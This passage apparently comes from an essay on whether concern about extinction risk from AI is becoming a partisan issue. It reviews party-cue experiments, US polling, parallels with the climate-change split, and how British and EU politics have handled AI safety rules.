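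The risk of extinction could also become a partisan issue. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible Democratic candidate for president, accused "tech titans" of building bunkers while warning that their own AI might cause human extinction. People who first hear about extinction risk in a speech like this may take it for a Democratic attack on rich Republicans.

### Whether party cues change minds about AI

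An experiment could show whether leaders' positions are causing the gaps in the polls. Researchers would randomly assign Republicans to three groups and describe the same AI safety law to each. They would tell one group that Trump supports the law, tell another that he opposes it, and leave out his view for the third. Any large difference in support between the groups would come from what they were told about Trump's view. To have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect, the researchers would need about 1,600 Republicans in each group, which is more than the total sample of many polls.

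Published experiments on whether a politician's support changes voters' views of AI laws are hard to find, so the best evidence comes from other policies. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope reported in 2019 that many Republicans moved towards a policy after learning that Trump supported it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative. The effect was strongest among people who knew less about politics and those who identified most strongly as Republicans. Most voters know little about AI laws, so a clear instruction from Trump might have a considerable effect.

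Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested in 2023 whether cues from party leaders make people ignore arguments. They gave about 4,500 Americans messages on 24 policies, and told some of them that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's position often changed opinions more than the message did, but the messages were about as persuasive to people who had been told the leader disagreed as to everyone else.

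If AI works in the same way, Trump's opposition would lower Republican support for a safety law, but campaigners could still persuade some Republicans by giving reasons for it. Polarization would then be somewhat less damaging than in the strongest version of the fear, in which nobody on the other side listens anymore.

The opinion polls fit this account but can't confirm it. Conservative Republicans became less concerned about AI in general between 2023 and 2026, while Trump was promoting the industry. They may have been following him, or they may have begun using AI at work and found it useful. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 44 percent of Republicans and 35 percent of Democrats said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year, but this doesn't show which explanation is right.

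### Climate change at a similar stage

Climate change became national news in 1988, and strong partisans were about 18 points apart on it by the end of 1997. AI risk became national news in 2023 and reached comparable gaps within about three years. But Americans now divide by party on far more subjects than in 1997, so an 11-point gap means less than it did then.

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote was also on one narrow proposal, and it does not rule out a later split over AI risk as a whole. Senators were just as united against the terms of the Kyoto Protocol in July 1997, and the public began to divide over climate change within months.

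Several causes of the climate split are already present:

- A president has taken a prominent position, and politicians in the other party are campaigning against it.
- An industry with a great deal of money is spending it to prevent regulation.
- The proposed remedy is government regulation, which many Republicans dislike. Republicans in the AP-NORC poll agreed with Democrats about keeping AI under human control, but those on the right in the Politico poll were less willing to support a pause.

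Other causes of the partisan split over climate change are weak or missing for AI risk. The best-known people warning about AI include the heads of the companies that build it, whereas oil companies paid for advertisements that cast doubt on global warming. No Democrat is as closely identified with AI risk as Al Gore was with the climate. The Blaze, a conservative outlet founded by Glenn Beck, who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence, told its readers that both political sides had the same fear. No prominent Republican has yet lost a primary for supporting AI safety, as Bob Inglis did after he proposed a carbon tax.

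The most important difference from climate change is that concern about extinction from AI has not fallen among conservatives, the more sceptical side, whereas Republican belief in global warming fell sharply between 2001 and 2010. If conservative concern starts to fall while liberal concern stays high, AI risk will look much more like climate change.

### Britain and the European Union

AI risk has not sharply divided British parties, even as power passed from the Conservatives to Labour. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, set up a government institute to test advanced AI and held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI in its 2024 manifesto, won the election and then delayed the law. Lawmakers from several parties backed ControlAI's call for such rules, so their dispute was less with a rival party than with ministers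 worried about economic growth.

The European Parliament approved the European Union's AI Act by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The act includes safety duties for the developers of the most powerful models. No political group has a majority in the Parliament, so a law needs support from several groups, and a group that opposes one law may need its opponents' help with the next.

The strongest resistance to those duties had come from national governments. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy asked for companies to regulate themselves instead. France had a centrist president, Germany a Social Democratic chancellor and Italy a right-wing prime minister. France and Germany also had young AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones.
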